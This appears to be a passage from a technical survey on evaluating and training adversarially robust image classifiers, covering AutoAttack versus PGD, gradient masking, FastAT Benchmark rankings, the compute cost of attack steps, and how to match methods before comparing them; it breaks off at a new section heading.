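Random restarts can reveal weaknesses that extra attack steps miss. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reported 57.4% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 model. Raising the attack to 100 steps lowered this only to 57.2%, as if the attack had converged. With 1,000 random restarts of the 100-step attack, accuracy fell to 52.9%. The restart test used only 1,000 images, so its sampling error is about 1.6 points, but AutoAttack later also gave a lower figure, 54.92%, on the full test set. Mosbach and colleagues found the reason by examining the loss over 10,000 restarts on single images. For some images,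 only a few starting points led to a loss high enough to guarantee an error.

The choice of loss can matter more than steps, step sizes and restarts. With $p_i$ for the probability and $z_i$ for the logit of class $i$, and $y$ for the correct class, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

If the model is almost certain of the correct class, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so the whole gradient is close to zero. PGD with a per-pixel budget uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a small gradient doesn't weaken the attack unless the computer rounds it to exactly zero. The attack then has no direction to follow, and taking more steps doesn't help.

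Multiplying all of a model's logits by 1,000 changes no prediction, so the model is no more robust, but it pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, which can shrink the gradients that attacks such as PGD rely on. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model with this problem. Almost every gradient entry was zero, and a 100-step PGD attack had little effect. Dividing the logits by a constant restored the gradients and gave a much lower robust accuracy.

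### How AutoAttack works

AutoAttack addresses all three problems by choosing its step sizes automatically, using more than one loss and including an attack that needs no gradients. It runs the following four attacks in order, each only on the images for which the earlier attacks failed.

1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss takes 100 steps to make the model misclassify the image in any way.
2. Auto-PGD with a loss that compares logits aims for a particular wrong class. It makes nine runs of 100 steps, one for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
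3. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, again with nine target classes and 100 steps for each.
4. Square Attack searches at random, using only the model's output scores, for up to 5,000 queries.

An image that withstands everything has thus faced 1,900 gradient-based iterations and 5,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, nine targets cover every wrong class.

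Auto-PGD starts with a large step size of 2ε, which lets it explore the whole allowed region, and reduces it when progress slows. In a 100-step run, it reviews the step size after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review increased the loss, or if it left the step size unchanged at the last review and the best loss hasn't improved since. After halving, it continues from the best point found so far. In the one-pixel example, halving the step size once, from 2 to 1, lets the attack reach the peak from either δ = 4 or δ = 6. Each update also keeps part of the previous movement.

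Auto-PGD's schedule depends on the total number of steps. When given more steps, it explores for longer, so its loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher. Stopping a 1,000-step run after 100 steps therefore differs from a 100-step run.

The loss in the targeted attack is a ratio of differences between logits. For a target class $t$, with $z_{\pi_1}\ge z_{\pi_2}\ge\dots$ for the logits in descending order, it is

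$$-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{\pi_1}-\tfrac12\,(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})} .$$

Multiplying every logit by the same number scales the numerator and denominator of the loss by the same factor, so a developer can't weaken the attack by rescaling the model's outputs. On the model with vanishing gradients, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy only from 81.30% on clean inputs to 79.67%. The targeted version reduced it to 41.16%.

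Croce and Hein measured the effects of the loss and the step size separately on 43 models. The best fixed-step version of PGD gave an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with the untargeted logit-ratio loss. Auto-PGD, which adapts its step size, gave 54.00% and 48.53%. Changing the loss lowered the average by four to five points, while adapting the step size lowered it by one or two.

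The full AutoAttack gave a lower score than the original paper reported for 48 of 49 models without random components. The difference exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the one exception, the original evaluation used 180 restarts of 200 steps and gave a score 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack's. AutoAttack also changed some rankings. For example, "free" adversarial training had a slightly higher published score than Wong and colleagues' single-step model (46.19% against 46.06%), but a lower one under AutoAttack (41.47% against 43.21%).

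AutoAttack is strong partly because it counts an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The combined score is never higher than the lowest score from a single attack, and it is lower when different attacks succeed on different images. On one CIFAR-10 model, for example, the best single attack reduced accuracy to 31.19%, while the four together reduced it to 29.35%. Carlini and colleagues also recommend this scoring because it avoids inconclusive reports that one defence is better against attack X and another against attack Y.

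### Rank changes in the FastAT Benchmark

Pan and Yao evaluated 21 training methods under the same conditions with PGD-10, PGD-20, PGD-50 and AutoAttack. The table gives robust accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, averaged over three runs. LIET, SSAT and ELLE are single-step methods.

| Training method | PGD-10 | PGD-20 | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 55.05 | 54.28 | 54.17 | 50.49 |
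| LIET | 56.69 | 56.12 | 55.97 | 49.99 |
| SSAT | 52.40 | 51.70 | 51.46 | 38.33 |
| PGD without weight averaging | 48.35 | 46.74 | 46.31 | 44.33 |
| ELLE | 50.74 | 48.89 | 47.19 | 32.46 |

LIET leads weight-averaged PGD training by 1.64 points under a 10-step PGD attack (PGD-10) and by 1.80 points under a 50-step one (PGD-50), but trails it by 0.50 points under AutoAttack, a different kind of attack. Among all 21 methods, weight-averaged PGD training ranks seventh under PGD-10, eighth under PGD-50 and first under AutoAttack.

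The half-point difference is small but probably real, since the standard deviation between runs is 0.15 points for both methods. The order also reverses on CIFAR-100, where LIET leads by 0.33 points under PGD-10 but trails by 0.26 under AutoAttack. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, LIET stays slightly ahead under both attacks. It seems fair to call the two methods about equally robust, but someone who saw only the PGD results would have reported a clear win for the single-step method.

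Under PGD-50, SSAT's accuracy is 5.15 points higher than that of PGD training without weight averaging, but under AutoAttack it is 6.00 points lower. SSAT's accuracy drops by less than a point from PGD-10 to PGD-50, and then by another 13 points under AutoAttack.

One of ELLE's three runs collapsed, but this is hard to see from its averages or its accuracy under PGD. If the other two runs scored about the same as each other, the means and standard deviations imply that the collapsed run had about 47% accuracy under PGD-10, 37% under PGD-50 and 3% under AutoAttack. A researcher who tested only with PGD-10 would have seen the runs differ by a few points, which is normal.

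The PGD evaluation favours several single-step methods here, although it might be expected to favour PGD-trained models. Many of these single-step methods add penalties that smooth the loss or pull predictions together, which may weaken the signal that PGD gets from cross-entropy. AutoAttack's use of a different loss and its targeting of particular classes probably account for most of the gap between the PGD and AutoAttack scores. On Pan's own models, trained with penalties of this kind, the two Auto-PGD attacks alone came within 0.02 points of the full AutoAttack score, so FAB and Square Attack contributed almost nothing. Separate scores for the four attacks on LIET and SSAT would test this explanation directly.

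### Convergence, restarts and adaptation

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the attack's success against the number of steps until the curve levels off, and then doubling the steps to check that the success doesn't change. They see few realistic situations in which an attacker could compute 100 steps but not 1,000. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, attacks with a step size of 1/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps. They also recommend trying several step sizes and at least ten random starts.

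An attack must pass the doubling test, but passing doesn't prove that it is strong. The attack on SSAT would have passed, because going from 20 to 50 steps lowered SSAT's accuracy by only 0.24 points. Carlini and colleagues therefore also call for different kinds of attack, including some that don't use gradients. PGD and an almost identical method without a random start count as one attack for this purpose.

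Above all, evaluators should adapt the attack to the defence. They should ask why existing attacks might fail against the particular model being tested, then design one that avoids that obstacle. Standard attacks with default settings aren't enough, because their developers tuned them against older defences.

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with some adaptive evaluation, but in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences they examined. Many developers had tested their defence with an attack that had defeated an earlier one, without adapting it. The successful attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers and used only known techniques. In several cases the original attack had maximised a loss that didn't correspond to misclassification, so even a perfect optimiser could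 have failed. No single attack worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

Many combinations of a new defence with adversarial training have turned out to be less robust than adversarial training alone. If the new defence stops the training attack from finding damaging perturbations, the model never learns to resist them. A developer who then tests with the same weak attack won't notice that robustness has fallen.

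Adapting the attack also affects which baseline figures a comparison should use. Carlini and colleagues say that if a later attack has reduced a defence's accuracy from 99% to 80%, new papers should quote 80%, because the original result was wrong. A defence that beats the published 27.9% for adversarial logit pairing on ImageNet has therefore not beaten a strong baseline.

### Where AutoAttack is unreliable

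AutoAttack applies the same procedure to every model, so it can't replace an adaptive attack. Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of defence from the RobustBench leaderboard because no standard attack is reliable against them. These are models whose gradients are generally zero, models with random components and models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image.

AutoAttack can also overstate the robustness of models that meet the rules, such as k-Winners-Take-All, a network that keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which values are kept, so the output jumps and the gradient is a poor guide to the output for nearby images. The original paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. FAB caused no additional errors, and the targeted Auto-PGD attack left accuracy at 32.34%. Square Attack,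 which doesn't use gradients, reduced it to 20.44%, and the full AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%. Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one reduced accuracy to 7.40%.

A black-box attack had done much better than the attacks with full access to the model, which was a warning sign that the result might be unreliable. RobustBench now flags such potentially unreliable results so that researchers can follow up with an adaptive attack, and its leaderboard also lists the lowest accuracy from any outside evaluation. Outside evaluations also help because some defences may gradually become adapted to a fixed attack when every developer aims for a good score under it.

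### Evaluation practice in 2026

AutoAttack is still the standard tool for RobustBench, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), but a score labelled "AutoAttack" may come from a reduced version. To save computation, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and tests only a quarter of the CIFAR images. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs all four attacks on 1,024 images.

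Leaving out FAB often makes no difference, but it was the strongest single attack on three of the CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested, all with accuracies between 26% and 35%. The smaller samples also add random error. With robust accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 1.0 point for 2,500 images and 1.6 points for 1,024. Both are larger than the half-point difference between LIET and weight-averaged PGD training. Testing both models on the same images reduces the error in their difference, but this doesn't help when comparing results from papers that used different samples.

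Some researchers vary the attack as well as reporting a single score. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) raises the number of evaluation steps from 10 to 500 and repeats the test with three kinds of loss. Its method stays ahead of the baselines beyond 200 steps. Using several losses makes this result more convincing than a longer cross-entropy attack would, because PGD tends to level off early. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) evaluates models with groups of attacks that search for the smallest damaging perturbation, and compares these groups with AutoAttack at limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. Stating the limit makes it easier to tell whether higher accuracy comes from a better model or a shorter search.

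Pan also checks which images survive. The images that were hard to attack with AutoAttack were largely the same across 16 healthy models, with an average rank correlation of 0.82, but a collapsed model had a correlation of only 0.386. An unusual pattern of surviving images can therefore be a reason to test a model further, although a new kind of defence might also produce one.

*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, finds that no single test for gradient masking yet covers fixed and randomised models, models that combine text and images, and AI agents. It cites defences that use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to clean the input before classification. Earlier evaluations of these defences computed incorrect gradients through the cleaning stage, which made the attacks too weak.

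The same mistake has appeared in privacy research. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studies attacks that reconstruct training data from a model. Developers had built defences that change the gradients these attacks need, then tested them with fixed attacks and settings. Simple adaptations of the attacks recovered substantially more of the private data.

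## What an attack step costs in computation and time

The training attack runs on every batch, so its total computation grows with both the length of training and the number of attack steps. In ten-step training, the attack accounts for about nine-tenths of the computation.

### Counting passes

Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which calculates the loss from the input, and a backward pass, which works back through the network to find how the loss changes. Each attack step needs one forward–backward pass and the weight update needs another, so training with K attack steps takes K + 1 such passes per batch, compared with one for ordinary training. *Adversarial training for free!* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2019) gives the same count. Random starts and clipping take so little computation that de Jorge and colleagues leave them out of the count.

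| Training method | Passes for the attack | Passes in total | Total relative to FGSM training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| FGSM or N-FGSM | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| PGD-2 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| PGD-7 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| PGD-10 | 10 | 11 | 5.5 |

A PGD-10 attack takes ten times as much computation as an FGSM attack, but PGD-10 training takes only 5.5 times as much as FGSM training, because both also have to update the weights. De Jorge and colleagues write that a PGD-10 attack takes ten times as much computation as N-FGSM, which is correct for the attack alone, but in one figure caption they apply the same factor to PGD-10 training as a whole. In their appendix, they count two passes for N-FGSM, one of them for the weight update. Counted the same way, PGD-10 training takes 11 passes, which is 5.5 times as many.

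Extra steps soon add little robustness for the computation they require. In the experiments by de Jorge and colleagues at a budget of 8/255, the second step added twice as much robust accuracy as the next eight together. By the count above, two steps required 50% more computation than one, while going from two steps to ten multiplied the computation by 3.7.

### The measured cost of one step

The K + 1 rule counts an attack step as the same amount of computation as a weight update, which is slightly too high. Both require a backward pass, in which each layer computes a gradient and passes it to the layer before it. A weight update also requires the gradient of each layer's weights, which an attack doesn't use. If the forward pass and the two parts of the backward pass take equal time, an attack step takes two-thirds as long as a weight update. This saving disappears if the software computes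 the weight gradients anyway and discards them.

Training times from Shafahi and colleagues fall between these two cases. On CIFAR-100, ordinary training of a wide network took 811 minutes, PGD-2 training took 2,053 and PGD-7 training took 5,157. In both PGD runs, each attack step added 621 minutes, about 77% of the ordinary training time, so training time grew linearly with the number of steps. At that rate, PGD-10 training would take 4.9 times as long as FGSM training, somewhat less than the 5.5 times in the table.

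### Why "single-step" does not fix the cost

"Free" adversarial training removes the separate attack pass. One backward pass produces both the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the image:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\lambda\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta,y),\qquad \delta\leftarrow\Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta+\varepsilon\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\delta,y))\big).$$

The algorithm updates both the weights and the perturbation using gradients computed before the weights change. A single pass would update each image's perturbation only once, so the algorithm trains on the same batch *m* times in a row and carries the perturbation from one repetition to the next. It also divides the number of epochs by *m* to keep the total number of passes equal to that of ordinary training.

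Shafahi and colleagues used the free method with *m* = 8 to train a wide network on CIFAR-10 in 785 minutes. Ordinary training took 780 minutes and PGD-7 training took 5,418. The free method reached 46.82% robust accuracy under PGD-20 and 85.96% clean accuracy, compared with 45.84% and 87.25% for PGD-7 training. Fewer repetitions took the same time but gave a weaker defence, with 33.92% robust accuracy at *m* = 2. More repetitions reduced clean accuracy to 83.94% at *m* = 10.

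The step count of this method is open to interpretation. De Jorge and colleagues group it with single-step methods, while Pan and Yao call it a multi-step approximation. With *m* = 8, each batch goes through eight gradient steps, but the weights change after every one, so the attack takes only one step against each version of the model.

Other single-step methods add computation that the step count leaves out. GradAlign needs a second differentiation for its penalty. MultiGrad computes gradients at three random points near the image before taking its one step, for a total of four passes, which is more than PGD-2 training needs. Pan's single-step method needs three forward passes, one at the noisy starting point, one at the perturbed image and one at the clean image, whose output enters the training loss. Pan tried several ways to avoid the third pass, but none worked as well.

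Pan and Yao measured such differences by training every method for 100 epochs with batches of 128 images. All the methods in the table except free and PGD training use a single attack step.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 time (s) | Relative to FGSM | Tiny-ImageNet time (s) | Tiny-ImageNet peak GPU memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 1,941 | 0.97 | 8,163 | 4.56 |
| Free | 1,979 | 0.99 | 8,293 | 4.57 |
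| FGSM | 1,996 | 1.00 | 8,109 | 4.56 |
| LIET | 2,605 | 1.31 | 11,463 | 4.61 |
| FGSM-PGI | 2,647 | 1.33 | 11,200 | 18.57 |
| GradAlign | 5,612 | 2.81 | 35,944 | 6.76 |
| PGD without weight averaging | 6,954 | 3.48 | 28,575 | 4.47 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 7,027 | 3.52 | 28,573 | 4.56 |

On CIFAR-10, GradAlign took 2.8 times as long as FGSM training, close to the factor of three that de Jorge and colleagues assume. On Tiny-ImageNet, it took 4.4 times as long as FGSM training and 26% longer than PGD training, even though it needs only one attack step.

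Pan's method took 1.05 hours on the same benchmark, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest single-step methods with two passes and about two hours for PGD training. Pan describes PGD training as needing several times as much computation when discussing CIFAR-10, but roughly twice as much when discussing CIFAR-100. The reported hours support the lower figure.

Free training took about as long as FGSM in the benchmark, although it needs half as many passes for each weight update. Pan and Yao don't explain why, but their version may have made more updates. Small differences in the table mean little. N-FGSM does slightly more work than FGSM but finished 55 seconds sooner, and LIET took 10% less time on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, although the two datasets have the same number of images, at the same size. The benchmark reports no spread for its times.

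### Inferring a missing step count

Pan and Yao don't state how many attack steps their PGD training used. The times offer a way to estimate it. Under the K + 1 rule,

$$\frac{K+1}{2}\approx\frac{6954}{1996}\approx3.5,\qquad\text{so}\quad K\approx6 .$$

The same calculation gives 5.5 steps on CIFAR-100 and 6.0 on Tiny-ImageNet. Most PGD recipes use seven or ten steps, so six would be unusual, and the rule probably leaves something out. If an attack step takes 77% as long as a weight update, as it did for Shafahi and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 estimate rises to 6.7.

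Work that every method shares also lowers the estimate, because it lengthens a short run proportionally more than a long one. In the benchmark, this work includes a PGD-10 attack on 1,000 held-out images after each epoch, which adds about 10% to the passes of FGSM training but only about 2% to those of PGD-10 training. Pan and Yao don't say whether their times include such an attack.

Assuming that each pass takes the same time and the shared work takes a fixed time, seven-step training would fit the CIFAR-10 times if the shared work took about 340 seconds over the whole run. By the same arithmetic, the PGD-10 checks would take about 170 seconds for one set of weights, or 340 for both the current weights and their running average. Pan's analysis uses benchmark curves for both, so the estimated time for the checks is a reasonable match for the shared work.

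Ten steps would require about 890 seconds of shared work, nearly half of the FGSM run, and the checks would account for at most a quarter of that. Slow data loading could account for the rest, but it seems more likely that the run used seven steps, as in the CIFAR-10 recipe of Mądry and colleagues. The benchmark loads a separate configuration file for each method, so the PGD file would show which number is right. Until someone checks it, it isn't safe to treat the benchmark's PGD result as a PGD-10 result.

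### What each cost measure leaves out

The number of passes doesn't depend on hardware, and readers can usually work it out from a description of the algorithm. De Jorge and colleagues trained on two types of GPU, V100 and P100, which would have made their running times hard to compare but doesn't affect their pass counts. However, a pass through a large network counts the same as a pass through a small one. There is also no obvious number of passes to assign to GradAlign's second differentiation, so de Jorge and colleagues had to borrow a measured factor for it.

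Floating-point operations, or FLOPs, are the additions and multiplications in a computation. Counting them accounts for the size of the network and the images, and for unusual computations such as GradAlign's, but not for how efficiently a GPU carries them out. Tiny-ImageNet images have four times as many pixel values as CIFAR-10 images, and the training set has twice as many images, so an epoch takes roughly eight times as many operations if a similar network processes the images at full resolution. Yet FGSM training in the benchmark took only 4.1 times as long. CIFAR-10's smaller images may leave part of a GPU idle. Different hardware for the two datasets could also explain the result, and Pan and Yao don't name their GPUs.

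Wall-clock time, the time between the start and end of training, includes everything a developer has to wait for, but it depends on the quality of the code and the choice of hardware as well as the method. Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model to 45% accuracy under PGD in six minutes, and report that free training took ten hours to reach the same level. On ImageNet, the times were 12 and 50 hours. The attack can't explain the hundredfold difference on CIFAR-10, since their method, FGSM with a random start, needs two passes per weight update and free training needs one. Much of that gain came from standard techniques for training networks faster, which developers could also apply to other methods.

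Hours also need to be multiplied by the number of processors. Shafahi and colleagues trained their ImageNet model in about two days on four P100 GPUs, or roughly 190 GPU-hours. They note that adversarial logit pairing used 53 GPUs of the same type. Two days on that many GPUs would have been more than 2,500 GPU-hours.

The total computation also depends on the length of training. With $K$ attack steps, $E$ epochs take $E(K+1)$ passes over the training set. FGSM training for 200 epochs takes 400 passes, more than the 330 that PGD-10 training takes in 30 epochs. De Jorge and colleagues trained their other methods for 30 epochs but gave free training 96, counting repetitions, because Wong and colleagues had found that it needed a longer schedule to produce comparable results. Free training therefore took 96 passes over the data and FGSM took 60, so free training used 1.6 times as much computation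 in total despite using half as much per update. Wong and colleagues describe FGSM training with a random start as no more demanding than ordinary training in practice. Since each update takes twice as many passes, that can be true only if training is shorter or more efficient in some other way.

Peak memory determines whether a method fits on a given GPU, and it depends little on the number of attack steps. PGD training with weight averaging used 4.56 GB on Tiny-ImageNet, the same as FGSM training, because each attack step can discard its intermediate results before the next one begins. FGSM-PGI used 18.57 GB, four times as much as N-FGSM, and scored 0.76 points higher under AutoAttack.

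This is probably because FGSM-PGI starts its attacks from perturbations saved earlier in training. Saving one perturbation for every Tiny-ImageNet training image takes about 4.8 GB in 32-bit numbers, so three copies would account for the difference. On CIFAR-10 a copy takes only 0.6 GB, and FGSM-PGI needed 2.54 GB in total. Keeping the copies in main memory would reduce GPU memory use, but training would be delayed while each batch's perturbations were transferred.

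## Ways to match methods before comparing them

Two training methods can differ in attack steps, computation, tuning and training data at once. Before comparing their robust accuracies, researchers have to decide which of these to hold equal, and that choice determines what the result shows about the methods.

| Held equal | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|
| Number of training attack steps | Does a new loss or penalty help when the attack is equally long? |
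| Total computation or training time | Which method makes a model most robust on a given budget? |
| Care taken in tuning, with costs reported | What can each method achieve at its best, and at what cost? |
| Only the evaluation | How robust can a classifier become by any means? |

### Equal attack steps

A step-matched comparison gives every method the same number of attack steps in training. It suits tests of a new loss or regulariser, because extra steps can't explain a gain in robustness. Differences in other settings can still explain one, as happened with TRADES.

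TRADES changes the loss used in PGD training, and both methods usually use ten attack steps. Pang and colleagues noticed that the TRADES code and the PGD code of Rice and colleagues also differed in two settings that look minor: weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero during training, and the mode of batch normalisation during the attack. Batch normalisation rescales a network's internal values, using the current batch's statistics in training mode and stored averages in evaluation mode. Pang and colleagues trained a wide network, WideResNet-34-10, on CIFAR-10 with different combinations of these settings. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack in per cent, at a budget of 8/255.

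| Weight decay | Normalisation mode | PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | Training | 48.72 | 50.94 |
| 0.0002 | Evaluation | not reported | 51.54 |
| 0.0005 | Training | 52.19 | 53.83 |
| 0.0005 | Evaluation | 51.93 | 53.80 |

TRADES leads by 1.6 to 2.2 points when both methods use the same settings. But when each method uses its original settings, PGD training (0.0005, training mode) beats TRADES (0.0002, evaluation mode) by 0.65 points. Anyone comparing only those results would have concluded that the TRADES loss brought no benefit. The mismatch may also help explain why Rice and colleagues found that PGD training with early stopping could match the best methods of the time.

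Weight decay mattered more than the choice of loss. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased the robust accuracy of PGD training from 46.43% to 52.19%, while clean accuracy stayed close to 86%, so a developer who tuned weight decay on clean images would miss the effect. Among 21 published recipes that Pang and colleagues listed, four used a weight decay of 0.0001, nine 0.0002 and eight 0.0005. The recipes also ranged from 30 to 300 epochs and from 32 to 256 images per batch. The optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, had a similar effect. On ResNet-18, switching from stochastic gradient descent with momentum to Adam lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.51% to 44.04%. Nine extra attack steps added only 3.21 points in the experiments of de Jorge and colleagues, so any of these differences could hide the effect of the steps or be mistaken for it.

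Comparing methods at the same number of attack steps is the wrong test for a method designed to save steps. Cutting PGD training to one step would turn it into FGSM with a random start, and beating that doesn't show whether a fast method can replace multi-step training. Methods with the same number of steps can also require different amounts of computation. GradAlign and N-FGSM both take one attack step, but GradAlign takes almost three times as long to train on CIFAR-10.

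### The FastAT Benchmark and its two PGD baselines

Pan and Yao built the FastAT Benchmark to remove differences in training recipe. They reimplemented 21 training methods in one codebase and ran each with three random seeds, without additional or synthetic images. All methods use ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a close variant, PreActResNet-18, on Tiny-ImageNet. All train for 100 epochs with the same optimiser, weight decay (0.0005), learning-rate schedule and rule for choosing the checkpoint.

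The benchmark reports training time and memory but does not equalise attack steps or computation. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy in per cent for selected methods. All except the two PGD versions use one attack step.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 | 26.90 | 19.77 |
| NuAT | 50.10 | 14.41 | 10.20 |
| LIET | 49.99 | 26.64 | 19.88 |
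| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 | 26.29 | 19.55 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64 | 26.20 | 18.74 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 | 24.86 | 18.79 |
| PGD without weight averaging | 44.33 | 21.44 | 17.04 |
| FGSM | 37.28 | 16.62 | 14.87 |

LIET, the method from *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination*, is meant to remove the information about the correct label that single-step perturbations can carry.

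On CIFAR-10, LIET beats PGD training by 5.66 points or loses to it by 0.50, depending on which PGD row serves as the baseline. The larger figure combines a difference between methods with the effect of weight averaging:

$$\underbrace{49.99-44.33}_{5.66}=\underbrace{(49.99-50.49)}_{-0.50}+\underbrace{(50.49-44.33)}_{6.16}.$$

If LIET's result includes averaging, only the −0.50 is a like-for-like comparison. More broadly, 15 fast methods score above PGD training without averaging on CIFAR-10, but none scores above PGD training with averaging.

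The paper is inconsistent about which methods used averaging. Pan and Yao write that they applied it to every method, so that it gives none an advantage, yet they list PGD training both with and without it. Plain PGD training seems to have been the exception, because it had the lowest peak memory of all the methods on all three datasets, 0.08 to 0.09 GB below PGD training with averaging. FGSM and N-FGSM used the same amount of memory as the averaged version. A running average requires a second copy of the weights, which takes about 0.045 GB for ResNet-18, so the gap is large enough for that copy and perhaps another one. Pan also says that averaging rescued the benchmark's FGSM result.

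This evidence is indirect. The benchmark loads one shared configuration file and a separate one for each method, and reading those files would settle the question. Until someone does, PGD training with averaging is the safer baseline.

Weight averaging was already known to help multi-step training. In 2021, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues found in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* that common image augmentations could raise robust accuracy considerably when combined with weight averaging. A newer method that includes averaging therefore has an advantage over an older PGD result without it.

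The gain of 6.16 points is still unusually large. Gowal and colleagues gained about 1.5 points from averaging, although they used a larger network and a different evaluation attack. The benchmark's plain PGD result also looks low compared with the ResNet-18 model of Pang and colleagues, which reached 48.51% under AutoAttack without averaging. LIET would lead that model by only 1.5 points. The learning rate may be one reason for the low PGD result, since Pang and colleagues kept it high until epoch 100 of 110, while Pan and Yao raised and lowered it gradually. A shared schedule gives every method the same conditions but may suit some better than others.

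Familiarity with a method may also improve its results, because developers usually know the best settings for their own methods. Pan and Yao worked on four entries, including LIET, that rank third, fifth, sixth and seventh on CIFAR-10, though this isn't evidence of bias.

### Equal computation

A compute-matched comparison gives every method the same total computation or training time. If methods A and B need $c_A$ and $c_B$ seconds per epoch, their numbers of epochs $E_A$ and $E_B$ have to satisfy

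$$E_A\,c_A=E_B\,c_B .$$

Matching training time is the natural rule for a developer with a fixed budget, who can use the time saved on attack steps for something else. In the FastAT Benchmark, 100 epochs took 2,605 seconds with LIET and 7,027 seconds with averaged PGD training, so a PGD run as short as LIET's would last about 37 epochs. Pan and Yao trained every method for 100 epochs, so their results don't include this run. It could be competitive, since de Jorge and colleagues trained their PGD-10 models for only 30 epochs.

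LIET could train for about 270 epochs in the time PGD training takes, but more epochs don't always help. In experiments by de Jorge and colleagues, N-FGSM's last checkpoint was almost 12 points less robust after a longer schedule than after the short one, and its best checkpoint was only slightly more robust. The extra time might help more if it were used to train a larger network. A compute-matched comparison can therefore be unfair to a fast method if the researcher uses the extra time badly.

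#### Cost–robustness frontiers

Comparing methods at several budgets avoids having to choose one. A method is on the Pareto frontier for training time and robustness if no other method is at least as good on both and better on one. On CIFAR-10, with robustness measured by AutoAttack accuracy, Pan and Yao find five such methods: FGSM-RS-CS, FGSM-UAP, LIET, NuAT and averaged PGD training. LIET's accuracy is 1.35 points higher than that of FGSM-RS-CS, and it takes 13 more minutes to train. PGD adds another 0.50 points over LIET but takes 74 minutes longer.

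On Tiny-ImageNet, PGD training is no longer on the frontier, because LIET scores 0.11 points higher and takes 40% as long. That lead is no larger than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, FGSM-UAP and LIET differ by only 53 seconds, so timing them again could remove FGSM-UAP from the frontier.

Each method also appears at only one training length. A true frontier would include PGD training for 20, 40 and 60 epochs, as well as PGD-2 with averaging, since PGD-2 did well for the compute it used in de Jorge and colleagues' experiments.

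#### Scaling laws

Researchers can also fit a curve that predicts robustness from computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) did this for CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measuring how robustness depends on network size, the amount of training data and the quality of synthetic images. They found that earlier leading models had used more computation than their robustness required. Their best model, WideResNet-94-16, reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, and their curves levelled off at about 90%.

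Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) used training FLOPs to compare a new defence with other models in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*. Their method adds random noise to each image, then repeatedly smooths it with an edge-preserving filter, during both training and use. They estimate that adversarial training with this preprocessing needs 15% to 50% of the computation that other models need for the same accuracy.

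The saving depends on the evaluation. Because the noise is random, a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over many noise samples is a stronger test than the standard version.

| CIFAR-10 model | Epochs | Synthetic images | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, Bartoldson and colleagues | 10,000 | 500 million | 73.71% | not reported |
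| WideResNet-82-12, Bartoldson and colleagues | 3,000 | 150 million | 71.41% | not reported |
| WideResNet-82-12 with preprocessing | 3,000 | 50 million | 74.32% | 73.00% |

The model with preprocessing leads the larger model by 0.61 points under the standard attack and trails it by 0.71 points under the stronger attack. It still leads the network of the same size by 1.59 points, using a third as many synthetic images, so some of the improvement in efficiency is probably real. Stalder and colleagues suspect that gradient masking by the filter accounts for part of the gain at larger perturbations. They also find that the advantage shrinks as models and training runs grow.

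Readers can't easily verify the reported amounts of computation. Stalder and colleagues estimate that their largest model took about 35% as much computation to train as the record model. But their model is half the size and was trained for 30% of the epochs, so it should need only about 15%. Their count also rises with the number of training epochs, so it doesn't seem to include generating the synthetic images.

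### Each method at its best setting

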